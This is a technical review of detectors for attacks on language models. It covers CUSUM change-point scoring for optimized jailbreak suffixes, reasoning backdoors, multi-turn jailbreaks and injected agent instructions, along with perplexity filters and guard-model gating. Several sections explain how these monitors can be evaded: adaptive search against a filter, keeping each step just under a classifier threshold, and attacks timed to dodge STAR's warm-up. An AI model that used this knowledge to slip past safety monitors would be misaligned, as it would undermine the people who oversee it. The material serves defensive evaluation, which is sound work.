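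$$\operatorname{Var}(s_t) = \operatorname{Var}(H_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(s_t \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

The last term comes from randomness in which token appears. A short system prompt therefore gives a less reliable baseline for surprisal than for entropy. A defender who already tunes the alarm threshold on sample prompts could estimate the baseline from those prompts instead.

The evidence favouring surprisal over entropy comes from only one model, however, and surprisal's advantage depends on the slack. At a slack of −0.5, F1 is 0.869 for surprisal and 0.832 for entropy, so the gap shrinks from 0.056 to 0.037. An error in the baseline acts like slack, so part of the gap may reflect how well each measurement was centred. CPD Online's standard deviation between folds on this model is 0.04, not much smaller than the 0.056 gap. The gain from accumulation is about three times that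 standard deviation.

Nikolenko and colleagues found that the order of entropies is also informative for harmful requests without suffixes. In middle layers, on one pair of datasets, the average entropy of a prompt had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.89 depending on the model, while Kendall's tau, which measures the trend, stayed between 0.79 and 0.83. In the final layer, over six pairs of datasets, the average reached 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen3, well above the trend measure. CPD Online takes its entropies from the final layer, so the average entropy of the whole prompt would be a natural baseline. The ablation doesn't include this baseline, and matching prompts for average surprisal does not guarantee that their average entropies match.

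### Slack

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried slacks of 0.5 and −0.5 on all six models. A slack of −0.5 adds half a unit to every standardized entropy.

| Model | F1, slack −0.5 | F1, slack 0 | F1, slack 0.5 | F1, best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
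| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.773 |

The average advantage over windowed filters falls from 0.07 at a slack of −0.5 to 0.04 at a slack of 0, and disappears at 0.5. Most of this drop comes from the Vicuna models. At a slack of 0.5, the advantage is negative on those models but still 0.01 to 0.05 on the other four.

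Negative slack improves detection but also causes more false alarms. On LLaMA-2-7B, the share of alarms that fall on benign prompts rises from 20.5% to 22.0%. Combined with the F1 scores, this implies that recall rises from about 84% to 89% and the false positive rate from about 22% to 25%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat a slack of −0.5 as a sensitivity check and use zero for their main results, because negative slack falls outside the classical CUSUM method.

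### Prompt length

Negative slack makes the score grow with the length of the prompt, even if nothing in the prompt changes. The whole prompt is one of the stretches that CUSUM searches. If it has $T$ tokens with an average standardized entropy of $\bar z$, the highest sum is therefore at least

$$T(\bar z - k).$$

With $k=-0.5$ and $\bar z=0$, this is 20 for a 40-token prompt and 60 for a 120-token prompt. For the shorter prompt to reach 60 in this way, its entropy would have to average one scale unit above the baseline. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give a threshold of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B at zero slack. With $k=-0.5$, ordinary text would reach that threshold and cause an alarm after about 88 tokens. Tuning would raise the threshold for this slack, but a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on long prompts would miss suffixes in short ones.

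Biologists face the same problem when they compare DNA or protein sequences by looking for the pair of segments with the highest total score. *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a guide from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, explains that the expected score of a random pair of letters must be negative, because otherwise long alignments would tend to score high whether or not the sequences were related. In CPD Online, a positive slack gives ordinary text the negative average this theory requires, provided the baseline is accurate.

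At zero slack, the score still depends on length, though less strongly. The next table gives the median highest sum for ordinary text, assuming independent, normally distributed measurements with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Slack | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 | about 5 |
| 0 | about 10 | about 35 |
| −0.5 | about 50 | about 500 |

The benchmark does not control for length, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report prompt lengths for either group. If the attacks tend to be longer, length explains part of CPD Online's gain.

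This is an inference, but some evidence supports it. Every attack consists of a request and a suffix, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the newer search methods as producing longer text. F1 is also highest at the slack where the score depends most on length, although this could instead be because fluent suffixes cause faint, lasting shifts that a high slack would cancel out.

Prompt length is even more likely to explain the good results with surprisal. Matching for perplexity gives the fluent attacks and the benign prompts nearly the same $\bar z$. If $\bar z$ is above the slack, the bound $T(\bar z-k)$ differs between the groups mainly because of the length $T$. In the earlier example, the 20-token prompt with its high values at the end reached 10. A 40-token prompt with alternating values reaches 10.5, although it contains no lasting change.

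Length probably doesn't fully explain CPD Online's results. On LLaMA-2-7B, the entropy sum stays low on benign prompts and climbs after an adversarial suffix begins, at a rate that does not depend on total length. CPD Online also keeps a small lead on four models at a slack of 0.5, where length should matter much less.

Shuffling the entropies within each prompt could help show whether CUSUM is detecting change points, because it preserves the prompt's length and average entropy but removes any change point. NCBI lists shuffled real sequences as one way to define what chance alone would produce. If CUSUM separated attacks from benign prompts nearly as well after both were shuffled, it would mostly be detecting length or average entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report no such test.

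Length affects some trained detectors too. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) gave several guard models increasingly long excerpts from each of 300 starting points in the middle of legal contracts. Some guards flagged nearly everything once an excerpt reached 16 to 24 tokens, before it completed a single sentence. Another guard's flag rate dropped by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Most guards flagged almost nothing at any length. Running CPD Online on similar excerpts would show how quickly its false alarms increase with length.

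A benchmark assembled from several collections can have other hidden differences. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier used internal features of Llama-3.1-8B to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 95% accuracy. A detector trained on such a mixture could learn to recognize the datasets instead of the attacks. CPD Online has only one tuned number, a threshold, so it cannot learn topics or writing styles, but it can still exploit a difference in length.

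### Attack families left out of tuning

A service will meet attacks that its operator did not have when choosing the threshold. To simulate this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one attack family at a time. They tuned the threshold on the remaining families and the benign prompts, then tested it on the missing family and the benign prompts. They repeated this for all six models and for pools of three, four and five families. "Best window" is the average result of the best windowed filter for each model and missing family.

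| Families in the pool | F1, CPD Online, slack 0 | F1, CPD Online, slack −0.5 | F1, best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The same and BEAST | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| All five | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

CPD Online's F1 advantage disappears at zero slack. Its small lead at a slack of −0.5 is weak evidence of an advantage, since results vary by about 0.15 between cases. AUROC is about the same for both methods, with CPD Online scoring 0.87 to 0.90 at a slack of −0.5.

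All these F1 scores are far below those on the main benchmark, largely because each test set has many more benign prompts than attacks, which lowers F1. Each set contains 100 to 312 attacks from a single family.

CPD Online had an estimated recall of 84% and an estimated false positive rate of 22% on LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows the F1 these rates would give with 1,012 benign prompts.

| Attacks in the test | F1 from flagging everything | F1 at 84% recall, 22% false positives |
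|---|---|---|
| 100 (BEAST) | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 200 (GCG, AutoDAN or AutoDAN-HGA) | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 312 (AdvPrompter) | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 1,012 (main benchmark) | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The average over the five families is about 0.55. Imbalance therefore explains most of the drop from 0.81 to 0.47, and the threshold probably explains the rest. When CPD Online detects the missing family poorly, the remaining attacks are easier to detect, so tuning can produce a higher threshold, which catches even fewer attacks from the missing family.

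*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that imbalance can also change which of two detectors has the higher F1. Imbalance probably doesn't explain why CPD Online lost its lead, at least on LLaMA-2-7B. The best windowed filter on that model had about the same recall but a false positive rate of 42%. With 200 attacks, its F1 would be 0.42, so imbalance should have widened CPD Online's lead to about 0.15.

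The choice of window may be one reason for the tie. Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the best of five window lengths separately for each model and missing family, after seeing the results. A defender facing a new attack could not do that, so the comparison is harder on CPD Online than a real deployment would be, though it is unclear by how much. Using a single window length chosen in advance would make the comparison fairer.

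The similar AUROC values are weak evidence about transfer to new attacks, because CPD Online's score has no trained parameters, so leaving a family out changes the threshold but not how the prompts rank. They do show that, averaged over families, the two methods rank attacks above benign prompts about equally well when the window length is chosen afterwards. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not run the CUSUM on surprisal, the best detector in the ablation, in this test, so it is unknown whether it would still have performed best.

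### Uncertainty in the model's answer

Separate evidence on uncertainty as a signal comes from detectors that, like SPD, examine the beginning of the model's answer. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, introduced one called SENTRY. It lets the model generate ten tokens and computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\big(-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big).$$

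The weight $w_i$ is larger for tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the answer more, and the weights add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of surprisal, despite the paper's title. The model always picks its most probable token in these tests, so surprisal is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over several.

Rubenbauer and colleagues used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks per model. These are typical scores for five of the eight models:

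| Model | Harmless | Harmful request | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |

On the Llama and Mistral models, jailbreaks clearly raise the model's uncertainty about how its response begins. A plain harmful request doesn't, because the model starts a refusal with high confidence. On Vicuna, successful jailbreaks produced slightly less uncertainty than harmless prompts, and SENTRY's F1 was only 0.45, compared with 0.84 on Llama 3 8B. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, since a model that readily answers harmful requests should show little uncertainty when jailbroken.

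The threshold was the 75th percentile of the scores on harmless prompts, so SENTRY flags about a quarter of them. SENTRY had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 1B on most models, but the comparison put Llama Guard at a disadvantage. It was given only the first ten tokens of each answer, and Rubenbauer and colleagues say that it needs considerably more text.

The jailbreaks were templates, not optimized suffixes, and all 50 for a given model used the same template with different requests. One template asks the model to adopt a persona and reply in a so-called cipher code, which could make the first few words of the reply uncertain even if the request were harmless. The experiment included no harmless requests in the same template, so it cannot separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of the strange instructions.

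*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested its detector on optimized attacks. The detector uses the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, and in one experiment it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on GCG and 0.92 on AutoDAN. Adding a short safety instruction before the prompt raised these to 0.999 and 0.96. These results support using the model's uncertainty about its answer to detect optimized attacks, but they aren't evidence that entropy rises inside the suffix, which CPD Online relies on.

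### Attackers who know the detector

Some of the benchmark's GCG suffixes were also optimized to make LLaMA Guard, a guard model, less likely to label the prompt unsafe. These suffixes test whether CPD Online can catch attacks that a guard model misses. No search in the benchmark took CPD Online's own score into account, so the benchmark does not test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

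Alshaalan and Rodrigues's warning about suffixes with small entropy shifts therefore remains untested. Rubenbauer and colleagues give a similar warning about SENTRY and assume in their tests that attackers do not adapt. Nikolenko and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

Boreiko and colleagues tested a perplexity filter that stopped one strong attack completely until the search took the filter into account. CPD Online's results on fixed attacks could be just as misleading. If uncertain positions make the search easier, avoiding them should make effective suffixes harder to find, but no published experiment has measured how much harder.

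## Tests of CUSUM on other attacks and errors

In 2026, researchers also tested CUSUM on other language-model problems. Itkin used it to find the start of a hallucination, meaning a claim in the model's answer that its source material does not support. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used it to detect backdoors, which make a model give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever a hidden trigger is present. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, and *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) used it to look for malicious instructions spread thinly over the material that an AI agent reads. None of these experiments involved an optimized suffix, but all four compared CUSUM with a score that does not accumulate, so they help show when accumulation is useful.

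### The scores and their baselines

| Study | One step | Score for each step | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itkin | a token of the answer | log-odds that the token is hallucinated | midpoint between the averages for faithful and hallucinated tokens |
| Park and colleagues | a token of the model's written reasoning | how much the input raises the token's log-probability | 2.0 |
| Yan and colleagues | a turn of the conversation | log-odds of a harmful answer | average on benign conversations |
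| Corll | an event, such as a message or a tool's output | a classifier's score from 0 to 1 | median on benign events |

The backdoors that Park and colleagues studied are in the user's message or the system prompt. The model's weights are unchanged, so inspecting them would reveal nothing. If $x$ is the whole input and $r_t$ is token $t$ of the reasoning, the score is

$$s_t = \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log p(r_t \mid r_{<t}).$$

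The second probability comes from running the model over its own reasoning again without the input. The idea is that a backdoor makes the model write reasoning it would hardly ever write otherwise. The slack is set as high as 2.0 because an ordinary question also makes its own answer more probable. With this slack, a token adds to the sum only if the input makes it more than 7.4 times as probable. A token that becomes 20 times as probable adds about 1, so nine of them in a row would pass the alarm threshold of 8.5. A single token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.5 adds 8.8, which is enough to cause an alarm.

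The sum stays at zero for the first ten tokens, because the model can't predict the first words of an answer well without the question. The check runs after the model finishes its answer. It took 0.21 seconds for grade-school mathematics problems on Llama 3 8B.

SafeDream gets its risk score $r_t$ from a small trained network that reads the internal state of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, just before each answer. It converts the score to log-odds and subtracts the benign average $\kappa$, so each turn contributes this amount to the CUSUM:

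$$\log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} - \kappa.$$

If $\kappa$ is −2, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.12, four turns with a risk of 0.3 add 1.15 each, for a total of 4.6. A filter that flagged single turns above 0.5 would pass all four. When the slack is the benign average, the sum has no downward drift in ordinary conversations, much as in CPD Online's main setting. This probably matters less here, because conversations in the main benchmark average only about five turns, which gives the sum little time to drift by chance.

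### How much accumulation adds to the score

Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination. Each detector's threshold allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens of faithful text.

| Detector | Mean delay in tokens, when caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, no accumulation | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, no accumulation | 17.9 | 40% |
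| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The first two detectors score each token separately from the same 33 features, which include the log-probabilities and checks on whether the source supports the text. The recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so it already accumulates evidence to some extent.

Replacing the linear score with the nonlinear one saves 12.9 tokens. Running CUSUM on the nonlinear score saves another 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 7.1. Replacing that score with the recurrent network saves 1.9 more, which could be chance. CUSUM also saves about 4.5 tokens with the linear score, but the result, roughly 26 tokens, is still much worse than the nonlinear score's without accumulation. In CPD Online's ablation, by contrast, accumulation raised F1 by 0.12 to 0.14, while the choice between surprisal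 and entropy changed it by at most 0.06. Both of those measurements are untrained, however, and a trained score might have made a larger difference there too.

The delays cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught, and the detectors did not catch the same ones. The recurrent network with CUSUM has the shortest delay in the table but catches the fewest hallucinations. If each miss counts as the longest delay possible in that answer, the delays are 56 to 66 tokens. Even 11.5 tokens is slow, because a hallucinated stretch lasts only about 11 tokens on average. Some misses are probably answers in which a false alarm came first, since Itkin gives no credit for an alarm before the hallucination starts. The answers average about 120 tokens, so this could happen often at one false alarm per 100 tokens.

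More informative features do not always produce a better score. Itkin added a feature that measures how much five other answers to the same question contradict each sentence. By one estimate, this increased the features' divergence between faithful and hallucinated tokens by 0.83 nats, but the retrained detector was no faster or more accurate.

STAR's score is so strong on some tasks that accumulation has nothing left to add. Park and colleagues tested three attacks on five sets of reasoning problems, with 500 attempts for each attack. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.98 in every case. These are the results for one of the attacks on Llama 3 8B when they removed one component at a time:

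| Task | AUROC, full STAR | Without CUSUM | Without warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ASDiv (mathematics) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Letter (manipulating letters) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

CUSUM makes a large difference only on CSQA. At a 5% false positive rate there, the detector catches every attack with CUSUM and fewer than 1% without it. On the letter task, a single token's score separates the groups perfectly. The pattern is the same for Qwen3 8B, where the value drops to 0.93 on CSQA and is at least 0.99 elsewhere.

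The near-perfect results do not extend to every model. In the ablation, full STAR reached only 0.75 on both mathematics sets with Ministral 8B. On the letter task with Qwen3 32B, its AUROC was 0.75 for one attack and 0.85 for another. For one attack on StrategyQA with Llama 3.3 70B, the paper reports both an AUROC of 0.83 and a recall of 99% at a 5% false positive rate. That recall implies an AUROC of at least 0.94, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

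STAR's fixed threshold is another weakness. For an attack through the system prompt on Qwen3 8B, the AUROC on GSM8K was 0.9997, but the F1 at a threshold of 8.5 was only 0.61. The score ranks attacks above benign answers almost perfectly, but the threshold is wrong for that model and attack. Park and colleagues say recalibration would fix this, which is likely, but recalibrating requires examples from each deployment.

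Corll found no clear benefit from accumulating scores when an attack is concentrated in one place. If a single event reveals the attack, checking the highest event score is enough. On nine such attacks and 40 benign runs, the highest CUSUM value had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the highest single-event score. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.03 to 0.10.

The SafeDream ablation is harder to interpret. Removing CUSUM raised recall from 88.7% to 93.8% and the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. CUSUM does suppress false alarms, as Yan and colleagues conclude, but so would a higher threshold on a detector without it. F1 hardly changed (0.89 with CUSUM and 0.88 without), so most of the effect could be equivalent to raising the threshold. Settling this would require comparing the two versions at the same false positive rate, as Itkin did. CUSUM is also less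 needed here because the model has processed the whole conversation by the time SafeDream reads its internal state, so the score for one turn can already reflect the earlier turns.

### Alarms before the model complies

SafeDream is meant to raise an alarm before the model gives a harmful answer. Yan and colleagues define the *lead* as the number of turns between the alarm and the first answer that at least two of three safety classifiers judge harmful. They compared SafeDream with eight other defences. Among those eight, TARS, which retrains the model, had the longest lead.

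| Benchmark | Lead, SafeDream | Lead, TARS | False positives, SafeDream | False positives, TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 turns | 0.38 | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 turns | 0.55 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 turns | 0.31 | 8.0% | 4.2% |

The five guard models in the comparison all had negative leads. On average they raised the alarm only after the model had complied.

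SafeDream raises alarms earlier by simulating future turns, not by using CUSUM. When the CUSUM sum is high but still below the alarm threshold, SafeDream simulates how its risk score would develop over the next three turns, eight times with the kind of messages attackers send and eight times with benign ones. If the attack messages would push the sum much higher than the benign ones, it raises the alarm immediately. On XGuard-Train, removing this simulation cut the lead from 1.11 turns to 0.53, while removing CUSUM increased it to 1.49. CUSUM therefore delays the alarm by 0.38 turns while it accumulates evidence, but it also reduces false alarms.

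A positive lead could mean that the detector is responding to the model's weakening resistance, but it could also be responding to an attacker's writing style from the first message. The benign conversations matched the attacks in topic and approximate length, which rules out the simplest shortcuts. However, GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations and an automated attack system wrote the XGuard-Train attacks, so the two could still differ in style. All the results also come from one target model.

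De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that the usual measures of detection barely reflect when a detector raises an alarm. They studied answers that get stuck in a repeating loop until they reach the length limit. A rule that flags an answer only at its last token, when it reaches the limit, had an AUROC of 0.999 on all three models they tested, although it can't give any advance warning. They propose fixing the false alarm rate first, then measuring how often the first alarm comes before the failure and comparing this with randomly timed alarms. On two of the models, trained detectors that read the model's internal state raised their first alarm before most of the loops began. On the third, they mostly reacted after the loop had begun, though their AUROC was still above 0.99.

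This criticism applies to any claim that a detector can interrupt an answer in time. It does not affect STAR, which examines finished answers, and hardly affects CPD Online, which examines prompts.

### When the score leans the wrong way

Corll's main experiment concerns attacks that keep every event just below 0.50, the score at which the classifier flags it. The slack in the first test was 0.43, so an event that escapes the classifier can add at most 0.07 to the sum. Four events at 0.48 add 0.20, while events at 0.42 add nothing, however many the attacker uses. CUSUM can therefore help only with attacks whose events mostly score in the narrow band between the slack and the classifier's threshold.

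In one type of task, where the agent works with code repositories and the attacker wants a copy, some events did fall in that band. Corll measured how much the attacker's text and harmless insertions each raised the highest CUSUM value in a run. The AUROC was 0.708 for four attacks and six harmless insertions, meaning that the attack had the larger increase in 17 of 24 pairs. Using the highest single event instead gave an AUROC of 0.417, so any signal comes from accumulation. If attacks and harmless insertions did not differ, a result at least as good as 0.708 would occur about 18% of the time. That estimate assumes the four attacks were independent, but they came from only three tasks. Corll presents the numbers as descriptive and explains that the benchmark has only three or four suitable tasks, so running more models on them would not add independent evidence.

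In the second test, with file, download and shopping tasks, the AUROC was 0.167 for three attacks. None of the three raised the highest CUSUM value, because the classifier scored their text below the slack. Reducing the slack does not help when harmless text scores as high as the attack or slightly higher, since the harmless text then gains at least as much. Corll tried slacks from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none that worked. At 0.25, the highest CUSUM value in the whole run did reach an AUROC of 0.889, but mainly because the attacked runs were longer and had higher scores to begin with. A negative slack in CPD Online could mislead in the same way. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a margin but cannot create one. Three attacks are too few to establish this, but it also follows from the arithmetic.

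If each step in an attack scores $d$ standard deviations above an ordinary step on average, then over $L$ independent steps, as with a window of tokens, the attack stands out by

$$d\sqrt{L}$$

standard deviations. With $d=0.2$ and 25 steps, that is a full standard deviation. With $d=0$ it stays at zero, and with $d=-0.2$ the attack looks more ordinary than ordinary text, by a full standard deviation. The slack also has to lie between the two averages, as Itkin's theorem on information rates assumes.

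STAR without its warm-up is an example of a negative margin. On the letter task, its AUROC fell to 0.07 with Llama 3 8B and 0.01 with Qwen3 8B, so benign answers must have scored higher than attacks almost every time. Park and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable probabilities at the start of an answer, but instability alone would push the AUROC toward 0.5. The first few tokens scored higher in benign answers than in attacks, and CUSUM carried that difference into the rest of the answer.

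Attackers can also target the warm-up. Park and colleagues tested attacks that take effect at the start of the reasoning, and argue that evading STAR this way makes an attack much less successful. That was true in most of their tests, but on StrategyQA the changed attack still succeeded 60% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B, and STAR's AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. With Qwen3 32B, the changed attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, slightly more than the original, and STAR caught only 25% of cases at a 5% false positive rate.

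A CUSUM can also fail because its score is based on a poor model of the data. Itkin tried the textbook version, which computes a log-likelihood ratio from normal distributions fitted to the 33 features. Its delay was about 41 tokens, longer than that of the linear score without accumulation. The features do not follow those distributions, so the sum accumulated mostly noise.

For CPD Online, the margin is the rise in entropy inside a suffix, but entropy does not rise in every kind of abnormal text. In the loops that De Negri and colleagues studied, the model becomes more confident as it repeats itself, so they had to reverse the sign of entropy to use it as a warning score. In Nikolenko and colleagues' experiments on harmful requests without suffixes, whether entropy rose or fell depended on the model. Before running CPD Online on a new model, a defender should therefore compare the entropies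 inside some working suffixes with those of ordinary prompts. If entropy is no higher in the suffixes on average, no choice of slack or alarm threshold can make up for it.

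## Evidence from deployed systems and simulated traffic

No operator appears to have published results from running CPD Online on live traffic, and most of the material on deployed perplexity filters is software documentation. Piet, Chow and colleagues write in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that testing on a provider's user traffic would measure a jailbreak detector most accurately, but that privacy restrictions make it infeasible. For CPD Online, the nearest substitute is a simulated stream of prompts in which attacks are a small minority.

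### CPD Online as a gate for LLaMA Guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues built the stream from 724 prompts with optimized suffixes and 16,573 benign prompts, so attacks make up 4.2% of its 17,297 prompts. They used it to test CPD Online as a *gate* for LLaMA Guard, Meta's guard model. CPD Online scores every prompt, and LLaMA Guard reads only those that reach a gating threshold. The system treats the rest as benign.

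The gate is meant to save computing time. On an H100 data-centre GPU, LLaMA Guard takes 0.55 seconds per prompt in version 1 and 0.51 seconds in version 2, in addition to the protected model's computing time.

| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Prompts the guard skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | none |
| LLaMA Guard 1 with CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
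| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | none |
| LLaMA Guard 2 with CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

The savings in the table come from a favourable choice of threshold. At the threshold with the highest F1, the guard skips only 22.3% of prompts with version 1 and 16.7% with version 2. Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead picked the threshold that skipped the most prompts among those with the same F1 to two decimals. F1 barely changes between these thresholds because it doesn't count benign prompts that pass correctly, which are the prompts a gate skips. The thresholds also appear to come from the same stream as the results, so the trade-off is likely to be somewhat worse on new traffic.

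The combined system flags a prompt only if CPD Online sends it on and LLaMA Guard then judges it unsafe. This gate can remove prompts from the guard's list but cannot add any, so recall and the number of false alarms can only fall. Recall fell by about 0.03 with version 1 and 0.02 with version 2, which is roughly 22 and 14 of the 724 attacks. With version 1, false alarms dropped from about 184 to about 139, which is why F1 rose slightly.

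Alshaalan and Rodrigues say in their conclusion that gating extends coverage to attacks aimed at both the protected model and the guard. The gate they tested cannot do this, because a suffix that LLaMA Guard misclassifies as safe gets through regardless of its CPD Online score. Treating a prompt as adversarial when either detector flags it would catch some of these attacks, but it would also add all of CPD Online's false alarms.

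The gate is still far better than chance. Skipping 42% of prompts at random would lose about 42% of the attacks that LLaMA Guard catches, while CPD Online lost about 4% of them, though it needed a very low threshold. Version 1 still processed 9,996 prompts, at most 724 of them attacks, so the gate forwarded at least 56% of the benign prompts. That rate is acceptable for a gate, though it would make CPD Online useless as an alarm.

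Windowed perplexity saved 18.2% of calls with version 1 and 13.5% with version 2, while whole-prompt perplexity saved almost none. Alshaalan and Rodrigues had sampled the benign prompts to have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, so a perplexity gate that catches the attacks must also forward nearly every benign prompt. Perplexity gates might save many more calls on a service whose users write more predictable text.

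### Harmful requests that the stream leaves out

Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose a rate of about 4% because toxic and unsafe inputs typically make up 3% to 10% of prompts in large conversation logs. Few of those inputs are likely to contain an optimized suffix. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, count 226 labelled jailbreaks of any kind (2.2%) among the 10,164 entries of ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot. They think the true number is slightly lower. Piet and colleagues leave optimized attacks out of their threat model because they consider them costly, dependent on expertise and less common. The share of real prompts that contain an optimized suffix could be far below 1%, but there seems to be no published measurement.

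Rarer attacks would hardly change the savings, since nearly all the skipped prompts are benign. A bigger problem is that the stream has no harmful requests without a suffix. LLaMA Guard is supposed to catch these too, but CPD Online lets them pass by design. If their entropies resemble those of ordinary requests, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe, the gate will skip many of them, perhaps as large a share as it skips of benign prompts. The measured drop in recall does not include this loss. An operator who relies on LLaMA Guard to stop plain harmful requests should not put CPD Online in front of it.

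### How many alarms are real

CPD Online could also be used on its own. If its recall were 85% and its false positive rate 22%, roughly the estimates for LLaMA-2-7B on the matched benchmark, it would catch about 615 attacks and flag about 3,650 benign prompts on a stream of this size and composition. Only about one alarm in seven would be a real attack.

In general, if a share $b$ of prompts are attacks, and the detector has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

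$$\frac{Rb}{Rb + F(1-b)}.$$

The next table gives this share for a recall of 85%.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | $F$ = 22% | $F$ = 1% | $F$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 14% | 79% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 8% |

The two right-hand columns are optimistic, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would also reduce recall.

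Whether one real alarm in seven is tolerable depends on how the service handles flagged prompts. Blocking them all turns away six ordinary users for each attacker, whereas sending them to LLaMA Guard delays most of those users by only another half second. LLaMA Guard version 1 wrongly flags about 1.1% of benign prompts in the stream, so if its errors are independent of CPD Online's, about 40 of the 3,650 users would be refused. The guard would process only a quarter of all prompts, but recall would fall to about 72% because an attack would have to trigger both detectors. A detector that decides which prompts reach the guard therefore needs a much lower threshold than one used as an alarm.

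The case for a gate also depends on the price of the second check. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious instructions in web pages, reports a cost of about $0.18 per 1,000 pages for a small trained detector and $19 to $181 for frontier models. Skipping 42% of the calls would save 8 cents per 1,000 pages with the small detector and between $8 and $76 with the frontier models. At that price, an operator could run the small detector on every input without a gate, and it also had a higher F1 than any of the general-purpose models.

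### Perplexity filters in released software

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks to chatbots, includes two perplexity tests. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* gives the tests' rules, default thresholds and error rates. Both tests compute perplexity with the large version of GPT-2.

The first test divides the length of the prompt by its perplexity and flags the prompt if

$$\frac{\text{length}}{\mathrm{PPL}} > 89.79.$$

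This test flags long, predictable text, whereas a perplexity filter normally flags unpredictable text. It suits human-written jailbreaks, which are often long stories in ordinary prose. Pratap and colleagues' normal perplexity detector missed all 100 such prompts, which they call a failure of deployment rather than design. A gibberish suffix makes NVIDIA's first test less likely to fire. In the earlier example with a 20-token request, the suffix doubled the prompt's length but raised its perplexity from 20 to 245, which would cut the score to about a sixth.

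The threshold is the mean score of NVIDIA's jailbreak examples. A few very high scores raise this mean well above NVIDIA's reported median of 47.32, so the test catches only 31.19% of the jailbreaks. It also flags 7.44% of the other prompts. Long documents are an obvious source of false alarms because, at a perplexity of 20, any text longer than about 1,800 units exceeds the threshold. If the unit is a character, that is roughly a page.

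NVIDIA's second test is closer to the filters of 2023. It computes perplexity separately for the beginning and end of the prompt, and flags the prompt if either value is above 1,845.65. It applies only to prompts of more than 20 words, where a word is any string between spaces. NVIDIA reports that it catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04% of non-jailbreak prompts.

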